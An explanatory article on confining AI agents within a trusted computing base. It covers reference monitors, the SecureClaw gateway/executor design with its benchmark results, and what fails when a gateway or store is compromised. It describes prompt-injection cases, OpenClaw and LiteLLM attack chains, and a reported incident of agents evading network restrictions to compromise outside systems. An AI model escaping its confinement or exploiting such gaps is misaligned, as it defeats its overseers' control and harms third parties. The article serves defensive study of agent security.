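# Trusted components in AI agent confinement: what fails when a gateway, executor, policy server or sandbox is compromised

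## What is a trusted computing base, and why does confining an AI agent need one?

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware and software whose failure can break a stated security guarantee. The guarantee holds even if everything else in the system has bugs, is badly configured or is under an attacker's control. The idea comes from US defence work in the 1970s and 1980s on how people with different security clearances could share a mainframe. Security researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads data and takes actions on somebody's behalf. Designs that confine agents usually leave the model outside the TCB and have a few other components enforce the rules, so the security of the whole system depends on those components.

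### Origins in military computing

In 1972 the US Air Force cleared every user of a shared computer to the level of the most secret file on it. This was expensive, but it removed the insider threat by definition. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's view of what it would take to drop that rule. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the operating system from inside. Commercial systems had little defence against such a person because their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental.

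The panel's proposal was to build around a reference monitor, the component that permits or refuses every security-relevant action. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up what that program's user may do with it. Anderson set three requirements:

- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch the protection off.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs skip the check, Anderson reasoned, those programs are part of the security apparatus too, and have to be tamper-proof and checkable themselves.
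- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Security engineers now call the second requirement complete mediation: no protected read or external action can avoid the monitor.

Anderson's example of a failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 mainframe running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could not serve as a reliable monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. The same problem arises with AI agents whenever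 a helper acts for an untrusted program, using authority the program lacks, with no check in between.

Anderson also doubted that attacking a system could show it to be secure. A team that fails to break in learns only that the system's security is unknown. Likewise, an agent benchmark on which no attack succeeds does not show that the tested system is secure.

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a standard for evaluating and buying computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, nicknamed the Orange Book. It graded systems in four divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A (verified protection), and used "trusted computing base" (TCB) for the security-relevant portions of a system. The term covers more than a small monitor, and the TCB may include the entire operating system if the checks are not gathered in one place. According to the Department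 of Defense, the best products have a reference monitor strong enough that most components can be completely untrusted. This appeals to anyone building agents because nobody can fully vouch for a language model.

### What "trusted" means

Here, "trusted" means "able to break the guarantee", not "trustworthy". A trusted component may be full of errors, and an excellent component is still outside the TCB if the guarantee doesn't depend on it. Each addition to the TCB is therefore one more thing that can fail and that somebody has to check.

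Which components belong to the TCB also depends on the guarantee. If a disk holds only encrypted files and the keys are stored on another machine, the disk can lose the files but cannot reveal them, so it is inside the TCB for availability and outside it for secrecy. An agent's owner wants at least two guarantees, that no unauthorised action goes out and that secrets do not leak, and the components that can break each one may differ.

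A guarantee also depends on things outside the monitor. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has identified each user correctly, that somebody physically protects the machine and its communications, and that the hardware works. The panel also wanted to protect the tools used to build the monitor, because a compiler with a hidden trap door could insert one into a program whose source code is clean.

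### Agents and prompt injection

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as AI models working for a person by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A tool is any function the model can request, such as a mail search or a shell command. If a person asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent email and save a summary, the agent searches the mailbox, opens the messages and writes a file. The model proposes each call, and an ordinary program runs the loop and passes the calls on. The model and that program together make up the runtime.

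In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions contained in text it was supposed to treat as data. This is possible because the user's request, web pages and tool outputs all reach the model as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from data. Older systems had the same problem, but engineers largely solved it. Processors can refuse to execute memory marked as data, and databases can take a query and the user's values separately.

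Language models have no equivalent that has held up against determined attackers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and two smaller organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. The record of broken defences supports this conjecture but does not prove it. A blanket ban on following instructions found in data would not work either, because an agent that reads the documentation of an unfamiliar tool is supposed to follow it.

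Two real cases from the position paper illustrate the damage. In the ChatGPT app for macOS, text from an untrusted document or website could get into the app's long-term memory, after which the app sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. This broke the assumption that only the user's own preferences reach that memory. In Claude Code, a programming agent, the developers required human approval for many commands that could send data off the machine, but one exempt command could also do so. Anderson's remark about exempt programs fits this case closely, because skipping the check had made the command part of the security apparatus, and nobody had examined it as such.

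### Why the model stays outside

The position paper treats the model the way an operating system treats a process: it may request anything but gets only what the rules allow. One reason is that attackers repeatedly evaded defences built into image classifiers, and they have done the same with language models with little extra effort.

The other part concerns the properties a reference monitor needs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that in many agent systems the model has become a central part of the TCB, because only its training prevents it from taking a forbidden action. Training gives a statistical guarantee. If a model refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%, which is easier than it sounds because small changes in wording or input can change the outcome. There is also no precise specification against which to prove the model correct. They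 compare this to hardware memory protection that works only with some probability, which nobody would build on.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, which is a weaker claim than calling it malicious. The paper neither assumes nor rules out that the model has misaligned aims, games its training objective or carries a backdoor in its parameters. A robust model makes defense easier, but the security argument must not depend on it. The paper also counts the model as a potential attacker of the TCB, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use, just as an operating-system kernel has to handle any system call from a hostile process.

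Inside the TCB the paper puts:

- the host operating system;
- the sandbox and other isolation mechanisms, which restrict what a process can read, write and reach over the network;
- the policy, meaning the explicit rules on actions and on flows of information;
- the reference monitor that applies the policy;
- in systems that track information flow, the security labels on data, together with the machinery that propagates and enforces them.

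Tools and their outputs generally stay outside the trusted computing base, except for any part of a tool that does enforcement. The monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them. The policy is the easiest component to overlook because it is text rather than machinery, but one overly permissive rule can undo the protection that all the other components provide. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy, and content that the agent reads cannot expand what it permits.

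As evidence, the paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and identifies the security principles each one violated. All eleven involve information flowing where it should not. Three involve incomplete mediation, and two involve a failure to protect the TCB from tampering. This retrospective analysis makes a good case that the old principles describe the new failures, but a weaker one that a system built on them would have stopped the attacks and remained useful. The paper acknowledges that the main gap is translating an agent's task into enforceable rules. Classical policies govern programs with a fixed purpose, while an agent's task arrives in everyday language and changes along the way. Existing translators mostly rely on another language model without checking its output, which brings a model back into the TCB.

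Another objection, from the opposite direction, is that a capable enough agent will break whatever confines it. The paper discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with some model-level safeguards off, got around network restrictions through a shared package service and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that the incident does not count against containment as such, because the service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and so mediation was never complete. That is right as far as it goes, but one can describe almost any escape this way afterwards, so the argument gives little assurance about the next one. It does show that a shared service that can act for the agent belongs inside the TCB, whether or not anyone has listed it there.

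### Two adversaries

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a design in which trusted components outside the runtime control both what the agent may read in full and what it may do. The paper considers two adversaries, and much confusion about agent security comes from mixing them up.

The first adversary plants instructions in content that the agent will read. The model may or may not follow them, so researchers can measure the attack's success rate over many attempts. The second adversary controls the runtime completely and can act regardless of what the model does. It can fabricate requests, change a recipient, replay an old approval, mix up sessions or try to guess the tokens that stand for protected data.

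A guarantee that holds against an attacker who fully controls the runtime also holds against one who can only inject instructions, because an attacker in control can directly do anything an injected instruction could make the runtime do. The reverse isn't necessarily true. For example, a low attack success rate on a prompt-injection benchmark may reflect a model that mostly ignores planted text, which doesn't help once the attacker has taken over the program around the model.

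The threat model assumes that neither adversary can compromise the trusted computing base. Ma and Schmid trust the gateway, data store, policy engine and executor for their core guarantees, and state that the design fails if the gateway or the executor is compromised.

### An invoice, an approver and six parts

Their running example is an office task. An agent reads an invoice and emails it to the person who has to approve it. Five parts handle the job in their design, and a sandbox makes a sixth:

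- The runtime, which is untrusted, plans the task and proposes the email.
- The gateway stands between the runtime and the invoice, gives the runtime a reference ID (an unguessable token in place of the document) with a short summary, and later puts the proposed email into a fixed form for checking.
- The protected store keeps the full invoice outside the runtime's memory.
- The policy engine decides whether this exact email may go to this recipient.
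- The executor, the only component able to send email, verifies the approval, fetches the invoice and sends it.
- The sandbox keeps the runtime's process away from the stored files and the mail service, so that it cannot go around the other parts.

Ma and Schmid do not list a sandbox among their components. They assume complete mediation, which an actual deployment has to enforce, usually with a sandbox. In the position paper's terms, the sandbox is the isolation mechanism, while the gateway, policy engine and executor together act as the reference monitor. All of them run on the host operating system.

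Suppose the invoice contains a planted line asking the agent to send it to a stranger. The runtime may comply and propose the email, but the policy engine can still refuse it. However, if the policy permits email to anyone in the company, a planted line naming the wrong colleague will succeed even when every trusted part works as specified. Ma and Schmid do not claim that an action the policy allows is the one the user wanted.

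An attacker who fully controls the runtime still faces the same checks, as long as the trusted parts are sound. But any trusted part may have a bug, a stolen key or a dishonest operator, so we need to know what its owner loses when it fails and which guarantees remain.

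## How does one design divide trust among a gateway, a policy engine and an executor?

SecureClaw controls reading at the gateway and acting at the executor. Ma and Schmid keep the two apart because blocking an action cannot undo an earlier leak. Once the full text of an invoice is in the model's context, the model can copy it into the agent's memory or into a message to another agent, and refusing the final email comes too late. (The company Adversa AI publishes an unrelated security plugin, also called SecureClaw, for the OpenClaw agent.)

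### Reading the invoice

When the agent asks for the invoice, the gateway puts it in the protected store and creates a new reference ID for it. The ID's record lists the caller and session it belongs to, the document version, an expiry time and the destinations where trusted components may use it. The runtime receives the ID and a short planning summary. It can copy the ID into a draft, save it or pass it to another agent, but only trusted components can exchange it for the invoice, after checking the caller, session and destination. This protects only the fields that the deployment has classified as sensitive, and any sensitive field left unclassified reaches the runtime as plain text.

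An attacker who controls the runtime might try to guess the IDs of documents it has never asked for. Ma and Schmid require IDs of at least 128 random bits, which gives 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If the attacker makes q guesses while N IDs are live, the chance of hitting any of them is at most

q × N / 2^128.

A million guesses against a thousand live IDs therefore have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of finding one. If the gateway generates IDs from a secret key, the bound gains a small extra term for the chance that an attacker can distinguish them from random IDs. The bound also depends on every failed lookup returning the same generic refusal, because a more informative error message could help an attacker guess.

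Ma and Schmid's Theorem 2 concerns secrecy in a version of the system where the runtime receives only reference IDs and harmless metadata, such as a document's type. An attacker who controls that runtime learns nothing about the stored values beyond the metadata, except with the tiny probability above. The proof compares the real system with a simulated one in which the IDs stand for nothing. Unless the attacker guesses a live ID, it sees the same thing in both systems, so what it sees cannot depend on the secrets.

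An agent that sees only an ID can't plan much, though, because it doesn't know whom the invoice concerns or what it is for. SecureClaw therefore ran with summaries in all of its benchmark tests. Ma and Schmid treat each summary as a declassification, meaning a deliberate release of information from a protected value. The summary keeps at most eight items from each list and 512 characters from each text field, and it replaces identifiers such as email addresses and bank account numbers with aliases.

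Theorem 3 bounds how much the summaries reveal about a secret. Suppose two versions of an invoice differ only in one secret, and the attacker sees the summary of one of them. The total variation distance, written Δ, measures how well the attacker could tell which version was summarized. Δ is 0 if the summaries give no clue and 1 if they always reveal the version. Over several reads, the attacker's advantage is at most the sum of the distances, capped at 1, plus twice the guessing term from Theorem 2.

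Ma and Schmid measured Δ on 122 pairs of inputs in 19 categories. The core of the summary function is deterministic, so each pair scores either 0 or 1. In 35 pairs the summaries differed, for an average of 0.287. That average depends on how many pairs they put in each category, and they warn against reading it as a worst case. It is more useful to look at which pairs differed:

- Swapping an email sender, a web address or a bank account number changed nothing in the summary.
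- Changes beyond the 512-character or eight-item limits didn't show either.
- Changes to free text within the limit always showed, as did changes to subject lines, to the first eight items of a list and to a counterparty's name written as plain text.

So the supplier's account number would stay hidden from the runtime, but the runtime would see a confidential remark in the opening lines of the invoice. For such a remark, Δ is 1 and Theorem 3 does not guarantee any secrecy. The attacker still gets only one bounded summary per authorised read, and knowing the remark does not help it get an unauthorised email past the executor. A deployment that needs more secrecy can release only metadata, which reduces Δ to 0 but gives the agent less information for planning.

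### Sending the email

After reading the summary, the runtime proposes an email to the approver with the invoice attached by reference ID. SecureClaw represents this request as five fields: the intent (send an email), the caller, the session, the inputs and the context. The context must include every other detail that could change what happens outside the system, such as the set of recipients, the channel, whether the action needs a person's confirmation, and the version of any document that might change.

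SecureClaw handles the request in two stages, preview and commit. During preview, the gateway serializes the five fields, writing them as a string of bytes under fixed rules so that the same request always produces the same string. It then applies HMAC-SHA256, a hash function that takes a secret key, to get a 256-bit digest. Changing one character of the request changes the digest, and nobody without the key can compute the new one.

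The gateway next asks the policy engine for a decision. The policy engine replies with an approval containing an action identifier, an identifier for the policy program, the digest, a time window and the decision. An authentication tag, computed with a different secret key, covers all of these. The runtime may hold the approval and present it later, but if it alters any of them, the tag no longer matches.

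At the commit stage the executor receives the request and the approval. It doesn't take the gateway's digest on faith. It serializes the request again, computes the digest itself, and sends the email only if all of the following hold:

1. The authentication tag on the approval is valid.
2. The approval covers this action identifier, policy program and digest together.
3. The digest the executor has just computed equals the one in the approval.
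4. The approval is within its time window.
5. Nobody has used this action identifier before.
6. The policy decision was "allow".
7. If the action needs a person's confirmation, there is a confirmation token for this exact action.
8. The reference IDs resolve properly, and any checks specific to the destination succeed.

If any check fails, the executor refuses the request. For example, a planted instruction might lead the runtime to change the email's recipient after the policy engine has approved it. The approval is genuine and unused, but the executor doesn't send the email because the digests of the approved and changed requests differ. Limiting an approval to one exact request is called request binding.

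In real agent products, what the executor does can differ from what somebody approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, for OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In twelve of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. One product ran a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out, and in another case an approved file transfer went ahead on a different machine. The advisories don't show how common such faults are, because all of them had to meet selection rules and thirteen concern OpenClaw.

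### What the authorisation theorem assumes

Ma and Schmid's Theorem 1 covers an attacker who controls the runtime completely, can ask for as many previews as it likes and can submit anything to the executor. The attacker wins if the executor accepts an action that has no matching approval, accepts a request that differs from the approved one, or accepts the same action identifier twice. The theorem says that

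P(attacker wins) ≤ P(forging an authentication tag) + ε(q),

where ε(q) is a bound on the chance that two different requests, among the q requests whose digests anyone computes, share a digest.

The proof rules out the attacker's options. If the executor accepts an approval that the policy engine never issued, someone has forged a tag. If the approval is genuine but belongs to a different request, two requests have the same digest. With both ruled out, the approval is genuine and the request matches the approved one byte for byte. The theorem's other premises must guarantee that identical bytes mean an identical action, and that the action happens only once.

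The two cryptographic terms are very small. By the usual estimate for a 256-bit digest, a trillion requests would produce a collision with a probability of about 4 in 10^54. Forging a tag without the key is similarly hopeless if HMAC-SHA256 is as strong as cryptographers believe. An attacker would do much better to look at the operational premises, which have no probability attached because they are either true of a deployment or false:

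- Every external action goes through the executor.
- The gateway and executor serialize requests in the same way, and the serialized request includes everything that can change the outcome.
- The record of used action identifiers is atomic and survives crashes. Two simultaneous requests cannot both pass the check, and a restart does not wipe the record.
- The executor enforces the time window, with clocks that agree closely enough, and any confirmation token belongs to the exact action.

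Each of these takes engineering work, and the proof cannot check that anyone has done it.

It is hard to establish that the serialized request is complete, because somebody has to think of every relevant detail in advance. If the address in the request is a mailing list and someone adds a stranger to the list after approval, the address and the digest stay the same, but the invoice reaches an extra person. The other five of Santos-Grueiro's advisories involve similar problems. In one, a user approved a script by name and the product later ran whatever the file then contained. SecureClaw's remedy is to include version identifiers for things that can change, but this only helps with the things the designers remembered to version.

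Permission can also change while the request stays the same. The executor checks the policy decision recorded in the approval but, according to the list above, does not ask the policy engine again. If the invoice's owner withdraws permission between preview and commit, an unexpired approval would still pass unless a destination-specific check catches the change. Such an email counts as authorised under Theorem 1. In comparing related designs, Santos-Grueiro credits SecureClaw with current authority, but judges "current" by each approval's own lifetime and revocation rules.

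Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested how much this gap between approval and execution can matter. A program simulated changes to permissions, targets and procedures after approval, which left 4,403 of the 10,302 resulting actions no longer valid. A check made only at approval time let all of the invalid actions through, and binding the action alone let through 2,665, or about 61%. Shu's own mechanism, which also compares the state of the permissions at the moment of execution, stopped them all. These rates depend on the mix of changes the program generated, so they don't predict rates in real deployments. On a test suite written by other researchers, Shu's mechanism let a quarter of the attacks through because some depended on facts it did not track. Adding more fields to the binding reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

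The replay premise has a similar weak spot. Theorem 1 rules out using the same action identifier twice, but an agent can get a second approval for the same thing. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent tries again with a fresh single-use approval. Both approvals are valid and used only once, but the user pays twice, even with no attacker involved. Across 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes such as timeouts, they found that agents often repeated equivalent calls.

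To fix this, Xu and colleagues propose keeping a durable record of the user's confirmation and of how many times the system may act on it. The outside service also has to recognise a retry by its key and return the earlier result instead of acting again. If the service can't do this, records on the agent's side can't guarantee that a payment happens only once after a crash. For the invoice, the worst outcome is an annoying but harmless duplicate email, but a deployment that moves money needs guarantees that Theorem 1 doesn't cover.

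### Benchmark results

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo gives agents office tasks such as banking, messaging and travel booking, with text planted to divert them. The tests used 629 AgentDojo tasks with attacks and 97 without. Agent Security Bench (ASB) supplied 2,000 tasks, 400 for each of five styles of injected instruction. AgentLeak tests whether private data escapes in the final output or through two internal channels between parts of the agent system. The tests used 496 AgentLeak scenarios with attacks and 500 without.

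The attack succeeded in 4 of the 629 AgentDojo cases (0.64%) and in none of the 2,000 ASB cases, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of 0.18% on the true ASB rate. On AgentLeak, private data leaked in 16 of the 496 attacked scenarios (3.2%). DRIFT, a defence that constrains planning with dynamic rules, let through 15 attacks on the same AgentDojo cases and leaked private data in 358 of the AgentLeak scenarios.

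Like SecureClaw, Faramesh checks an agent's actions, but it leaves private data in the runtime. As one would expect, it matched SecureClaw at blocking attacks on ASB, but its results on AgentLeak were the same as those of an agent with no defence. Leaks occurred through one internal channel in 93% of scenarios and through the other in 52%.

The policy allowed the action in all four remaining AgentDojo failures. In three, the attacker chose the recipient of a permitted type of action, and in the fourth, the agent made a permitted change to the wrong object. The executor worked as specified in all four cases, so a better executor would not have prevented them, though a more precise policy might have. Of the sixteen leaks, fifteen were in the final output and one was in an internal channel.

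A system can block every attack by refusing every action, so the share of tasks completed matters too. SecureClaw finished 88.9% of the ASB tasks, against 3.7% for Faramesh. On AgentDojo it finished only 56.6% of the attacked tasks and 60.8% of the ordinary ones. Part of the ASB figure comes from a recovery feature that offers the runtime a safe next step after a refusal. On a sample of 50 ASB tasks, this feature raised completion from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without it.

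The scoring also made allowances for SecureClaw's unusual interface. Trusted code turned reference IDs back into the literal values that the benchmark expected, because a correct answer containing an ID could otherwise count as wrong. In a separate set of AgentDojo runs, switching this off lowered completion under attack from 331 to 282 of 629 tasks, and successful attacks from one to none. A second allowance simulated a user clicking "confirm". No AgentDojo run used it, but AgentLeak's runs did when releasing final output. Ma and Schmid have no matching run without it, so its effect on AgentLeak's completion rates is unknown.

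All the main results come from the July 2024 version of gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model. Ma and Schmid later ran all 2,000 ASB tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.7-Plus too. With SecureClaw, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, and task completion ranged from 83.6% to 94.2%. Without it, attacks succeeded 49.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 64.6% on GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% on Qwen3.7-Plus, so newer models' ability to ignore planted text does not by itself explain the zero success rates.

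That result makes sense for actions the policy forbids, because the executor refuses them whichever model proposes them. We can infer less from it about the failures on AgentDojo, which depend on whether the model tries something harmful that the policy allows. A different model might do so more or less often. The five-model comparison covers only ASB. For AgentLeak, Ma and Schmid tried one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 50 scenarios and found no leaks in the channels they measured.

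### Removing one boundary at a time

To find out what the reference IDs and the executor's checks each do, Ma and Schmid switched them off separately on a small set of AgentLeak scenarios. The table shows leaks in the 24 attacked scenarios through the two internal channels, which AgentLeak labels C2 and C5.

| Configuration | Leaks through C2 | Leaks through C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both controls on | 0 | 0 |
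| Reference IDs only | 0 | 0 |
| Executor checks only | 5 | 2 |
| Both controls off | 6 | 1 |

The reference IDs account for the whole difference, and the executor's checks do not protect secrecy inside the agent. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 24 scenarios. The C2 difference between the full system and the one without reference IDs is barely statistically significant (p = 0.0496), and Ma and Schmid make no strong claim about C5.

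The executor test used a payment example. With its checks on, the executor made the legitimate payment and refused all four attacks: raising the amount from $100 to $10,000, redirecting the money, forging an approval and replaying an old one. All four succeeded when the checks were off. Reference IDs alone wouldn't have stopped them, because an attacker can misdirect a payment without knowing any secret.

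A larger test, the bypass suite, assumes that the attacker has taken over the runtime and skips the model. In 25 of its 29 cases, the attacker submits an invalid request or approval, such as a request whose recipient changed after approval, or an approval that has a damaged tag, has expired, has already been used or came from another session. SecureClaw refused all 25 and accepted the other four, which were legitimate requests.

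This is good evidence that the program performs the checks in its specification, but weaker evidence that those checks are sufficient, because the people who designed them also chose the attacks. Anderson's warning about penetration tests applies here too. If none of the designers thought of a case, such as the mailing list above, it would be missing from both the serialized request and the test suite.

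The checks add little delay compared with a typical model call, which takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. The executor's own verification took 0.2 milliseconds on average, and the whole authorisation took about 15. An optional variant that splits the policy engine between two policy servers took about 149 milliseconds.

### What no test attacked

In all these tests, the attacker acted either through text the agent read or from inside the runtime. No test gave the attacker control of the gateway, the protected store, the policy engine or the executor. The benchmark figures and the bypass suite therefore measure how SecureClaw behaves while its trusted components work, not what happens after one of them fails.

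In their experiments, Ma and Schmid ran all of those components on a single Apple workstation and called the language models over the internet. Trust was therefore divided only between programs, and anyone who took over the workstation's operating system could have reached every component. A deployment could put the components on separate machines with separate keys and administrators, but it would then have to handle network delays and partial outages, which the experiments did not cover.

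For failures of the trusted components Ma and Schmid offer analysis instead of experiments. They go through the effects of compromising each of the following:

- the runtime;
- the gateway;
- the protected store;
- the policy engine;
- one policy server, in the variant with two;
- both policy servers;
- the executor.

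## What fails when the gateway is compromised?

An attacker who takes over SecureClaw's gateway can read and disclose the protected documents that pass through it, because the gateway handles their full text. The attacker can also falsify requests before anyone approves them. Request binding may then lose its meaning, because the gateway writes the request that the approval covers. Ma and Schmid acknowledge both problems but analyze them in only two sentences, so readers have to work out the practical consequences from the protocol.

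An attacker who compromises the gateway can copy the invoice as it passes through to the protected store. Reference IDs and summary limits don't prevent this, because they only restrict what the gateway gives to the runtime. Documents stored before the attack are also at risk if the gateway's credentials let it read the store.

### A false request with a genuine approval

Ma and Schmid do not set out how request binding fails, so the following steps are a derivation from their protocol. Suppose Alice asks the agent to email the invoice to Ben, who has to approve it. The runtime proposes the email, and the gateway adds the caller, the session and the context. An attacker who controls the gateway can change the request at this point:

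1. The attacker replaces Ben's address with Carol's, or Alice's identity with that of somebody who has more permissions.
2. The gateway computes the digest of the altered request.
3. The policy engine finds that this caller may send invoices to this recipient, and issues an approval.
4. The executor receives the altered request, computes the same digest and sends the email.

The approval is genuine, unused and unexpired. The executor's recomputation can't reveal the change because it starts from the altered request, and the executor has no independent record of what Alice wanted. If the runtime delivered its own copy of the request, the digests would differ and the executor would refuse. But if the compromised gateway can reach the executor, the attacker can submit the altered version directly, or invent a request that the runtime never proposed. Request binding still prevents changes after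 approval, but here the gateway alters or invents the request before approval.

An attacker who controls the gateway still needs the policy engine's approval, and cannot forge that approval without the separate key that authenticates it. How much the policy still restricts the attacker depends on which fields each rule uses. The executor acts on some fields, such as an email's recipient address, so the policy engine checks the email's real destination even if the attacker changes the address. Other fields, such as who is asking, only describe the situation, and the attacker can fill them in with whatever the policy requires.

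| Example of a policy rule | After a gateway compromise |
|---|---|
| Email may go only to company addresses | Holds, because the executor uses the address that the policy engine checked |
| No single payment may exceed $5,000 | Holds for each payment, but the attacker can request several |
| Only the finance team may send invoices | Fails, because the gateway states who the caller is |
| Only invoices may go to the approver | Fails, because the gateway chooses which document an ID stands for |
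| A person must confirm each email | Holds only if the gateway controls neither what the person sees nor whether the executor asks for confirmation |

The rules that hold are reliable only if the policy engine computes the digest itself from the request it has judged. The executor recomputes the gateway's digest, but Ma and Schmid don't say that the policy engine does. If the policy engine copies the gateway's digest into the approval, an attacker could get it to judge a harmless request while approving the digest of a harmful one, and none of the rules in the table would be reliable.

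An attacker in the gateway already has the invoice's text and can also send it outside the company over the gateway's own network connection. The rule about company addresses doesn't prevent this because it only restricts email sent by the executor. Preventing it requires network restrictions on the gateway's machine, which SecureClaw's design does not include.

### Reading or altering the protected store

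An attacker who can read the protected store gets every value in it, from every session. Encrypting the store helps if the keys are on other machines, because the attacker then has to compromise another component.

An attacker who can also write to the store can make a reference ID resolve to the wrong document. Ma and Schmid warn of this for deployments that don't protect the store's records separately. In the invoice example, the attacker could link the invoice's ID to the payroll file. The request contains only the ID, so its digest doesn't change and the approval remains valid, but the executor sends Ben the payroll file. This breaks a premise of Theorem 1, that identical requests produce identical actions. A version number in the request doesn't prevent this if the attacker can change the version in the store's record to match. The attacker can also loosen the record's limits on caller,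 session and destination.

The damage is still narrower than after a gateway compromise, because the store doesn't write the request and so the attacker can't change, for example, the email's recipient. A deployment could reduce the risk further by having the gateway put an authentication tag on each record and on a hash of its document, using a key that the store doesn't have. The executor would check the tag before sending the email. The attacker could still delete records or restore an old one with its genuine tag, but could no longer swap the invoice for the payroll.

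### Leaks without an attacker

Even a gateway that works correctly lets sensitive fields through if they aren't marked as sensitive. Ma and Schmid measured the effect on all 996 AgentLeak scenarios by leaving randomly chosen protected fields unmarked. They counted a leak whenever the actual value of a protected field appeared in the final output or in either of the two internal channels. Their main results, which report 16 leaks, use a different measure, so the figures aren't comparable.

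| Protected fields missed | Attacked scenarios with a leak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 496 (3.6%) |
| 5% | 44 of 496 (8.9%) |
| 10% | 65 of 496 (13.1%) |
| 20% | 85 of 496 (17.1%) |

A 1% miss rate can affect more than 1% of scenarios because each scenario has about 45 protected fields on average. Protecting harmless fields is a much less serious mistake. When Ma and Schmid protected every sensitive field and up to 20% of the harmless ones, they found no leaks, and the agent still completed about 82% of its tasks.

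Ma and Schmid also built a detector that uses the privacy instruction, field names and data types, but not the values, to decide which fields to protect. It found 44,448 protected fields and missed 351, a recall of 99.22%, but it missed at least one field in 117 of the 996 tasks. The same number of random misses would have affected about 300 tasks, so the detector's errors were concentrated in certain tasks. The random-miss experiment is therefore an uncertain guide to how much a real detector would leak. They measured the detector's accuracy on their development data and did not report how much private data leaked when it ran with the agent.

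A cruder method chose the protected fields from the data schema alone. In a full run, none of those fields' values leaked through the three channels, and the agent completed 85.9% of tasks. When it is unclear whether a field needs protection, this evidence favors protecting it.

Nothing in the design would alert the owner to a missed field, because the gateway, policy engine and executor all behave as specified. Ma and Schmid consider this sort of false assurance the main risk of deploying SecureClaw.

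### From OpenClaw's gateway to the user's computer

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets an agent receive messages from chat apps and run commands on its user's computer. OpenClaw's gateway has more authority than SecureClaw's. It authenticates every connection, routes commands to the process that runs them, and manages the queue of commands awaiting approval. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway accounted for 121 of them, more than any other part, and 54 of those were of high or critical severity. The count also reflects where researchers looked, so it doesn't show that gateways are the weakest part of agents in general.

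Suwansathit and colleagues show how three faults combined into a route from a model's tool call to full control of the host:

- Code that connected to the gateway accepted whatever address its caller supplied, even if the caller was the model.
- Connecting meant sending an authentication token, so a false address gave the token to whoever ran the machine at that address.
- The gateway let anyone with the token change the rules on which commands needed approval. An attacker could approve a command in advance, and it would then run with the user's full privileges.

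Each assumption was reasonable on its own if no caller was malicious. OpenClaw's developers have since restricted the permitted addresses and closed the route for changing approval rules. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed the chain from those fixes and report no attack that used it.

The third fault did the most damage because the gateway's credentials gave access to both the policy and the commands it governed. In SecureClaw, the rules about company addresses and payment limits still apply to a compromised gateway. If the gateway's credentials also let it change the policy, those rules would offer no protection because the attacker could rewrite them first.

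Attackers could also impersonate OpenClaw's permitted users without breaking into anything. Thirteen advisories concern lists of permitted senders that identified people by names they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, anyone could set their display name to a permitted user's name and then give the agent instructions. On Telegram, if a permitted user gave up their username, whoever claimed it next also gained their access. The developers had a test confirming that the agent accepted messages from permitted Telegram usernames, and the fix reversed the test's expected result.

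### Two security incidents at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to many companies' language models. It also manages credentials for applications, which makes it an attractive target. Its two incidents in spring 2026 show what attackers can take from a gateway, although LiteLLM does not use reference IDs or SecureClaw's approval protocol.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions had malicious code in the gateway's server file. It searched the machine for:

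- environment variables;
- SSH keys, which give access to other machines;
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services;
- Kubernetes tokens, which control clusters of servers;
- database passwords.

The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters. LiteLLM lists stolen credentials but does not mention stolen prompts or model replies. Code inside the gateway's server could in principle have read those too, so affected users cannot rule out their theft from the list alone.

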